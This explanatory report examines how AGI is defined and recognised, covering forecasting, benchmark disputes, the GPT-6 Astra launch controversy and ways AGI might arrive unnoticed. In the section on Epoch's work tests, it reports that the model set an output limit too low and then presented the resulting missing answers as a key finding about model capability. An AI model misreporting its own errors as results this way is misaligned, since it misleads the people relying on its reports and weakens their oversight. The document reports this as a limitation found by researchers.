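# Uncertainty about how AGI will arrive and whether the response to AI will look like an overreaction

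## What the two doubts are and the terms they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute exactly where the threshold lies. Several large companies are trying to build it. The idea has steered trillions of dollars of investment, according to Musser (2026) in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and has begun to appear in government strategies and policies. There are two doubts about this activity. The first is whether people will agree that AGI has arrived, if it does. The second is whether today's spending, alarm and lawmaking will look, some years from now, like a sensible response to the evidence of the time or like an overreaction.

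Even the people building the technology doubt whether AGI will be recognized when it arrives. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, telling an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that the two of them would probably disagree about the year it arrived. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model might mark the arrival of AGI, researchers who had worked towards it for decades disagreed.

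The two doubts are separate, because whether AGI arrives does not settle whether people who spent heavily and worried loudly about AI overreacted. AGI could arrive and prove easy to control, and if good evidence of this was available early, a sweeping ban would have been excessive. Software that nobody calls AGI could also break into enough hospitals and power grids to justify strict rules. The table gives one invented future for each combination.

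| | The response was proportionate | The response was excessive |
|---|---|---|
| People agree that AGI arrived | By 2031 AI runs whole companies, and even long-standing sceptics call it AGI. The data centres are busy, and compulsory testing has stopped several dangerous releases. | By 2031 nearly everyone calls the leading systems AGI. They run on cheap hardware and are easy to control, as good studies had indicated since 2027. Half the data centres stand empty, and a ban that legislators passed anyway in 2028 has kept useful systems out of hospitals. |
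| People do not agree that AGI arrived | By 2031 AI does most office work but still fails at odd things, and researchers still argue about the word. The spending has paid for itself, and security rules have blunted a wave of AI-run cyberattacks. | Progress levels off in 2028, and AI settles in as a useful tool that few people call AGI. Investors who ignored years of weak revenue lose most of their money. Emergency laws, which rested on thin evidence from the start, remain in force. |

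"Excessive" here means larger than the evidence of the time justified. A precaution that merely turned out to be unnecessary does not count.

Real responses will be messier than the table. Investors could build far too many data centres while legislators do too little about AI-assisted hacking, and the table has no column for a response that is simply too small. The two answers are also linked in practice, even though neither settles the other. If people agree that AGI has arrived, they are presumably more likely to think the money was well spent. But if offices ran largely on AI while researchers still disagreed about what counts as AGI, that disagreement would seem rather unimportant.

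### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term, according to TIME. It appears in his 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. His main worry was manufacturing by tiny self-copying machines, and he discussed advanced AI as a second technology that could upset the military balance.

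Gubrud still gave a demanding definition. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that equal or outdo the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military work that calls for intelligence. What mattered was whether a machine could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, not whether it was conscious or modelled on the brain. He also predicted that real systems would be only roughly humanlike and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". This bears directly on the doubt about recognition, because if it is right, there may never be a day when a machine is simply level with a person.

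Hardly anyone noticed that first use, and around 2002 a second group coined the term again. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities under the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel explained that he thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt that the phrase lacked pizazz but used it because it was the best suggestion he had.

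In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using the older term “strong AI”. First, its natural opposite is “weak AI”, a needlessly disparaging name for systems such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Second, philosophers already used “strong AI” for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

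The new name caught on because some researchers were unhappy with the field's direction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that they thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as chess, and that "AGI" was an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term less fondly because she thinks it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, even though much of the "narrow" work later helped to advance machine intelligence.

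"AGI" spread as a book title and a rallying term, and neither use required a threshold for what counts. Goertzel himself conceded that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and a co-author collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. This vagueness did little harm while AGI was a distant ambition, but it matters much more once companies claim to be close.

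### Frontier AI, benchmarks and the state of things in December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A chess engine is not frontier AI, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. The models that qualify change quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led one important measure in January 2026, but by the autumn the leading models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

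A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, reports a score of 98% on it, so even a much better model could gain only two more points. Benchmarks can also rank the same models in different orders. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on this index GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

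A high benchmark score is weaker evidence of how well a model does real work than one might hope. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why. Benchmark designers often aim to separate new models from older ones rather than from people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Companies also sometimes train their models to do well on the tests.

Hong and colleagues therefore gave AI models tasks from Epoch's own working week, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had handed it in. While running a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models under test too low, so 22% of the runs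 returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Still, the researchers had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time and Epoch has partly handed it over.

As of December 2026, AI is remarkably strong but also oddly unreliable. AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, can complete programming work that would take a skilled person more than a working day. Early in the year, the testing nonprofit METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take experts roughly 12 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that rapid improvement was continuing in November. AI has also contributed to major results in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published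 a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations that maintain the checking tools endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). AI is also widely used, with OpenAI alone reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Yet when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at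 real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest leaders, met Epoch's standard for employees.

AI models tend to be strongest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, because developers can train them by rewarding correct answers. They tend to be weaker at tasks like choosing a worthwhile research question, where the choice can't be checked or can be checked only years later. How far progress on the first kind of task will carry over to the second is one of the largest uncertainties in the subject, and it contributes to both doubts.

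### How forecasters state what they do not know

A forecaster who says "AGI in 2032" could be nearly certain of that year or only guessing. A probability distribution shows how confident they are by dividing 100% among all the possible answers. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 40% for 2028 to 2032, 30% for 2033 to 2045, and 20% for later or never.

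The median forecast is the date that this person thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. Here it is the end of 2032, where the running total reaches 50%. Forecasts of AGI usually come as medians, partly because "never" can't be averaged with a year. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer, normally with 5% left over at each end. In this example it would start some time before the end of 2027 and end after 2045, or have no end if "never" alone had more than a 5% chance. The same belief can therefore be described as "2032" or as "from about 2027 to possibly never", and newspapers tend to print the first.

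A real forecast has the same parts. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted the length of the longest software task that the best AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it. The leading model was at about five hours, and the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year would bring that to somewhat less than 20. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. She gave a 20% chance to a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40, so her 60% interval was about 15 to 40 hours, and her 90% interval would have been wider.

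By 5 March METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours. Cotra had expected growth from five hours to 24 over the whole year, which is a little over two doublings. Going from five to 12 takes one and a quarter, so more than half of that growth had happened in about seven weeks. She called her forecast much too conservative. But the estimate was imprecise because METR had few very long tasks to test with. Its 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than Cotra's whole range for December. AI forecasters are often unsure about current capabilities as well as future ones.

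Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. To test it, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, on matters from laundry robots to the value of the leading companies. For the numerical questions, he asked for a 90% interval instead of a single guess. If a well-calibrated reader gave 30 such intervals, about 27 should contain the answer. A reader with only 18 correct intervals was probably overconfident and drew the ranges too narrow. Getting all 30 right is weak evidence that the ranges were too wide, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do so only about 4% of the time if the questions were unrelated.

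However, questions about AI are usually related. One unexpected breakthrough or funding crash could push a dozen answers outside their ranges together, so a bad score on 30 linked questions is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it looks. Good calibration can also be easy to achieve, because anyone can capture every answer with ranges too wide to be useful. Still, wide ranges are sometimes the honest choice. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) defends very wide ones that include both AI beyond human experts and a plateau.

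Forecasts of AGI are harder to check because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, and nobody can tell from a single event whether someone's 10% should have been 30%. The only available check is the forecaster's record on smaller questions whose answers everybody accepts. If people never agree on whether AGI has arrived, nobody will be able to score forecasts of its date.

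## Why definitions of AGI disagree about the same system

People who argue about whether an AI system is AGI often agree about what it can do. They disagree about which abilities count, which people to compare it with, and whether great strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The four most common definitions differ on these points.

### What each definition measures

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this to mean that you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, which is stricter than "most". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether physical work such as plumbing counts. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, points out in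 Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. In principle, then, a system could come to meet the definition because wages changed.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in "Levels of AGI", which rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). The tasks are non-physical and include learning new skills. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The systems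 of 2024 reached only the lowest level, "emerging". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees of it.

DeepMind has since changed its approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on tasks its developers have never seen and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This standard is easier to meet than one based on skilled adults, since most people who finished secondary school can't translate a contract or repair a program. But the new framework has no pass mark. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would want further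 scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They also admit that several faculties, including learning and attention, lack good tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does set a pass mark. It defines AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and it adapts psychologists' tests of people to measure them. Each of ten areas is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring the abilities of an educated mind, not specialised job skills, so a system could score 100% and still fall short of OpenAI's definition.

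The computer scientist François Chollet thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by the skills it already has. His definition, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two people start with the same knowledge and learn to drive equally well, one after 20 lessons and the other after 2,000, Chollet would say the quicker learner had shown more intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, therefore reserves "AGI" for a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Under this definition, a program that could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new card game wouldn't count as AGI.

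### How one system can pass and fail

The differences between these definitions would matter less if AI improved evenly. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, points out that if AI had climbed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Instead, the same system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others, a pattern often called "jaggedness".

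The table shows the effect with an invented system. A score of 100 matches a typical skilled adult, and the last column gives the share of all wages that employers pay for each ability.

| Ability | System's score | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 160 | 5% |
| Programming | 140 | 15% |
| Writing | 120 | 25% |
| Understanding images | 70 | 20% |
| Learning on the job | 30 | 35% |

The system's average score is 104, so it has passed the human level if judged by its average. If judged by its minimum, it isn't close, because it scores only 30 for learning on the job. If abilities are weighted by the wages they earn, it beats people at 45% of the total, just short of "most". That share could rise to 51% if employers paid a little more for writing and a little less for learning on the job, and the system would then qualify without any change to its software.

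Small choices within each rule also affect the result. The average is above 100 only because a very high score in mathematics offsets a low one in learning. If scores are capped at 100, as in an ordinary exam, the average falls to 80. The result under the economic rule also depends on whether one counts abilities or whole jobs. A lawyer has to write well, but also learn how a particular firm and its clients like things done. A system this bad at learning on the job might outperform people in hardly any complete jobs.

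In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues' score because a system can earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. The objection is fair for partial scores, where strength in one area can offset weakness in another. GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it was 57% of the way to doing what a person does. The objection is weaker against the 100% threshold, because each area is capped at ten points and a system must earn full marks in all of them to reach it.

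### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 these differences became a public argument. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Before the launch, he had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. But OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results without using the term "AGI", and Sam Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

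Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. He had an interest in the claim, though this doesn't make him wrong. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. The Chinese writer 吴 (2026) recalls in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that Huang had already told a podcast in March, about six months before Astra, that he thought AGI had been achieved. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

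The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester disagreed with Marcus and accused him of moving the goalposts. Marcus is one of the ten-area definition's 33 authors, yet he answered Huang with a different list, of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. Forrester has a point, because someone who helped write a definition might be expected to use it, but Huang had offered no definition.

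Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was in effect applying the minimum rule, under which one such failure is enough to show that a system isn't AGI. Brockman had stressed Astra's strengths, particularly its ability to operate a computer, often faster than any person. Both men could be right about Astra's abilities and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

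On 10 September the AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, including Alan Turing's imitation game, Marcus and Brundage's tasks, and measures of how long a task an AI can complete alone. It concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The existing results were very uneven. Astra scored about 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 41% on AutomationBench, a test of office processes. The two percentages are not on a common scale, so averaging them would make little sense.

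The AGI Society also warned against giving one system credit for another's work. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it. If AGI means one system with broad abilities, a collection of systems that each do something remarkable does not qualify.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

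Much of the case for Astra rested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple but unfamiliar games that ARC Prize built to test learning. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize gave the games to about 500 members of the public and counted their actions. A model's score depends on how its action count compares with theirs, so it earns less for solving a level in many actions than in few.

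ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, each from a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions during a task. ARC Prize's standard harness is identical for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning available from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

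Memory makes a large difference in these games. OpenAI had looked into this in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

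Memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort.

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with its predecessors or other companies' models, because they all faced the same conditions. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage wrongly compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. The gap between 7.8% and 62.7% is still startling, particularly since GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

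Astra's 99.9% score used memory features that any developer can switch on. This seems the fairer figure for a comparison with people, since the human players didn't lose their train of thought between moves. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Burnell and colleagues would rather test whole systems, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. They concede the awkward result that the same model will seem more or less intelligent depending on its harness.

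ARC Prize praised Astra's result as a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI. This was consistent with its statement at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Even on Chollet's terms, the result depends on how one defines efficiency. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But that run cost more than $17,000, while ARC Prize had paid people about $13 per game attempted, so the same money would have bought roughly 1,300 human attempts.

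Astra therefore comes closest to meeting the definition of AGI whose supporters declined to call Astra AGI. It does worse on the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Epoch AI would not have accepted any of Astra's office work from an employee, which is hard to reconcile with that standard.

### The argument that language models already qualified

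A similar argument had started in February 2026 over much weaker models. Four researchers from the University of California San Diego claimed in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

Chen and his co-authors started from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. They argued that it would be unfair to demand perfection of a machine, because we regard people as generally intelligent even though nobody knows everything or can do every task. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the paper, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, and the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and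 PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and his co-authors judged that the best models had reached the first two levels.

They met most objections by pointing out that people have similar faults. They compared models making things up to people having false memories. On models' lack of bodies, they cited Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was not thought less intelligent for it. They accepted that models need far more examples than children do, but argued that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays just as well as one who took a year. This last argument directly contradicts Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently one learns new skills.

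In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that the four researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Controlling one's movements is arguably a cognitive task that people perform. An alien that could only talk by radio might be very intelligent and still not meet the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises the four for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". General intelligence, in the sense of the broad ability any ordinary person has, is a lower standard than AGI, which requires matching people at almost everything.

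Tim Maudlin objected more radically that no amount of good behaviour would be enough to establish intelligence. A gigantic table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. We attribute intelligence to other people partly because we have good reason to think that they produce their answers in much the way we do. Maudlin's example shows that behaviour can't guarantee intelligence. It matters less to someone who is worried about jobs or safety, because a table that could run a company would put as many managers out of work as an intelligent system would. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that the test is circular, because engineers design language models to produce the signs of thought that the test looks for.

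Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that success on benchmarks does not show this because companies can train models for them. They cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

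Later events have weakened part of this reply. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical successes as isolated results, some on problems that had stayed open only because they were obscure. Navier–Stokes was not obscure, and neither was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that models can now handle novelty, at least in small games. The complaint about reliability has held up better, as Epoch's rejected work shows.

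### Whether to keep the word

Toner thinks it is time to give up the term AGI, which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness didn't matter when AI meant spam filters and systems for reading postcodes, because those were far from anything people meant by AGI. Today's best systems go beyond some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. One person may use the term to mean a 2025 chatbot with tools, another to mean AI that could run civilisation without us, and a third to mean a conscious machine that works just like a brain.

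She would rather people named the particular change they expect. One example could be AI that fully automates AI research, which might make progress much faster. Another is AI as adaptable as a person, which might cause permanent mass unemployment. A third is AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and so could continue without them. These changes might arrive years apart, and they call for different preparations.

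Todd also favours more precise terms, but he sees a risk in saying too early that AGI has arrived. If people decide that today's systems are AGI, and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and stop worrying about the more capable systems still to come. He was writing before Astra, but the concern applies equally to it.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the destination of a road trip, which is clear from far away but becomes vague up close. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London can follow the signs all day and still be unable to say whether they arrived at the ring road, the first suburbs or Trafalgar Square. London is still a real destination, and the driver's uncertainty doesn't mean it is far away. If AGI is similar, we would expect people to argue about its definition when it is close, although a badly defined term could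 cause the same arguments long before then.

Toner's cloud and Irving's road trip illustrate much the same point, that AGI has no sharp boundary. How much this vagueness matters depends on how far apart in time AI meets the main definitions. If it meets them all within a year or two, the exact date of arrival will matter mainly to historians. But uneven capability could keep them a decade apart, and governments and investors would then have to make most of their decisions while AI met some definitions but not others. Toner's specific milestones would be more useful to them than the label "AGI", and also more useful to companies whose contracts depend on the term.

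## How AGI could arrive without a moment everyone recognises

Even if everyone agreed on one definition of AGI, the first system to meet it might do so without anyone noticing at the time. This could happen in at least five ways, several of them at once.

### Growth that stays on its old path

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why AGI might not cause a visible jump in economic output. He had once looked for the effect of AI in the output figures, expecting to see a rise, but couldn't find one. He couldn't find the effects of computers or mobile phones either, though he considered both transformative. His explanation is that a new technology starts out incomplete and spreads slowly. The early iPhone, for example, had no App Store. By the time a device is good and most people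 own one, its effects have been spread over so many years that they can't be distinguished from the rest of economic growth, which continues at about 2% a year.

Karpathy expects the same of AI. In a call centre, for example, he expects AI to take about 80% of the work at first, while people handle the rest and supervise small teams of AIs. If AI's share then rises gradually, it will not take over on any particular day.

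Patel objected that computers and phones were tools for workers, whereas AGI would be labour itself, as if billions of talented people had joined the economy. Growth has also sped up before, from roughly 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, which cut the time an economy takes to double from about 350 years to 35. At the 20% Patel has in mind, doubling would take less than four years. Karpathy replied that computers were labour too, since they took over much clerical work, yet growth carried on as before.

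Patel's objection is a good reason to doubt that growth will stay at 2%, but it doesn't identify a moment when AGI arrives. He said himself that somebody looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not have found one key invention. Growth of 20% would be hard to overlook after a few years, but by then AGI might be several years old. Toner adds that, as she understands it, some who have thought hardest about this expect huge changes that might not show up in economic statistics. She finds physical measures such as energy use more helpful.

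### General ability from many narrower systems

AGI might also never be a single system. Drexler suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of AI services could be generally intelligent as a whole. One service might translate, another might design aircraft parts, and a third might decide which of the others to use. Some would develop new services, so the collection could expand to almost any task without any single service being an AGI.

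AGI could emerge from many AI agents working together, even if no single agent is generally intelligent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* and give the example of a financial report. One agent divides up the request. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from them, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. If agents can find and delegate tasks to each other through shared protocols, the range of tasks they can complete together may widen until it covers most of what people do. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduces a much better coordinator. In either case, tests of any single agent might show nothing unusual.

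Language models have weakened this argument, because one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. A single current model could probably fill all four roles in the financial report. Tomašev and colleagues answer that companies won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist will do. That is a plausible explanation of why networks of agents will exist, but it doesn't show that a network will be much more general than its best member.

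If patchwork AGI emerged, somebody would have to be looking for it to notice. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can routinely solve but their individual members can't, along with any stable clusters of agents that form. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which sets out a scheme for governing economies of AI agents, lists this kind of detection as a gap in the scheme's monitoring.

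### Systems that stay inside companies

A company might train a model that meets most definitions of AGI and keep it for its own research, because the model is dangerous, costly to run or too useful to share. Outsiders would see only the company's discoveries and its weaker products. By the time the company released something comparable, people would be used to the models released in between, and AGI would look like one more upgrade. Something similar happened on a small scale in September 2026, when people argued about Astra while the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof remained unreleased.

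The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), says that AI may already have dangerous capabilities and that finding out requires careful scientific evaluation. Outside scientists can't do that evaluation without access to the model.

The main reason to doubt that AGI could stay hidden is that AI companies are bad at keeping secrets. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills and work in private companies, not government laboratories. Companies also have enormous incentives to announce AGI. In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. If ideas spread that fast, no company could conceal AGI for long, but concealing it for a few months would be enough for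 the first system to go unrecognised.

### Standards that rise once a machine meets them

The "AI effect" is people's tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. When engineers build a machine that does a task supposedly requiring real intelligence, people notice how narrow or odd the machine is, decide that the task never required intelligence, and choose a harder one. If people do this every time, they will never accept that a machine is intelligent. 吴 recalls that Deep Blue's victory at chess, Watson's on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaGo's at Go each briefly made general intelligence seem close.

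Raising the standard for AGI is sometimes right. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that a machine can play chess superbly without being generally intelligent. People have also lowered the standard. Karpathy told Patel that he understood OpenAI's original goal as a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. People now routinely leave out physical work, which he considers a major concession. He guesses that purely digital work is only 10% to 20% of the economy.

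### What happened when a model passed the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed what became the best-known test of machine intelligence. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a controlled experiment using this test with 126 students and 158 paid online workers. In each of the 1,023 games analysed, an interrogator had five minutes to question a person and an AI side by side. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human. An AI that nobody could tell from a person would be picked about half the time.

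| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did when it was told to be an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, kept most answers under five words and didn't know much about the world. It passed the Turing test partly by appearing less knowledgeable than it was. Turing had imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but those in the study tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

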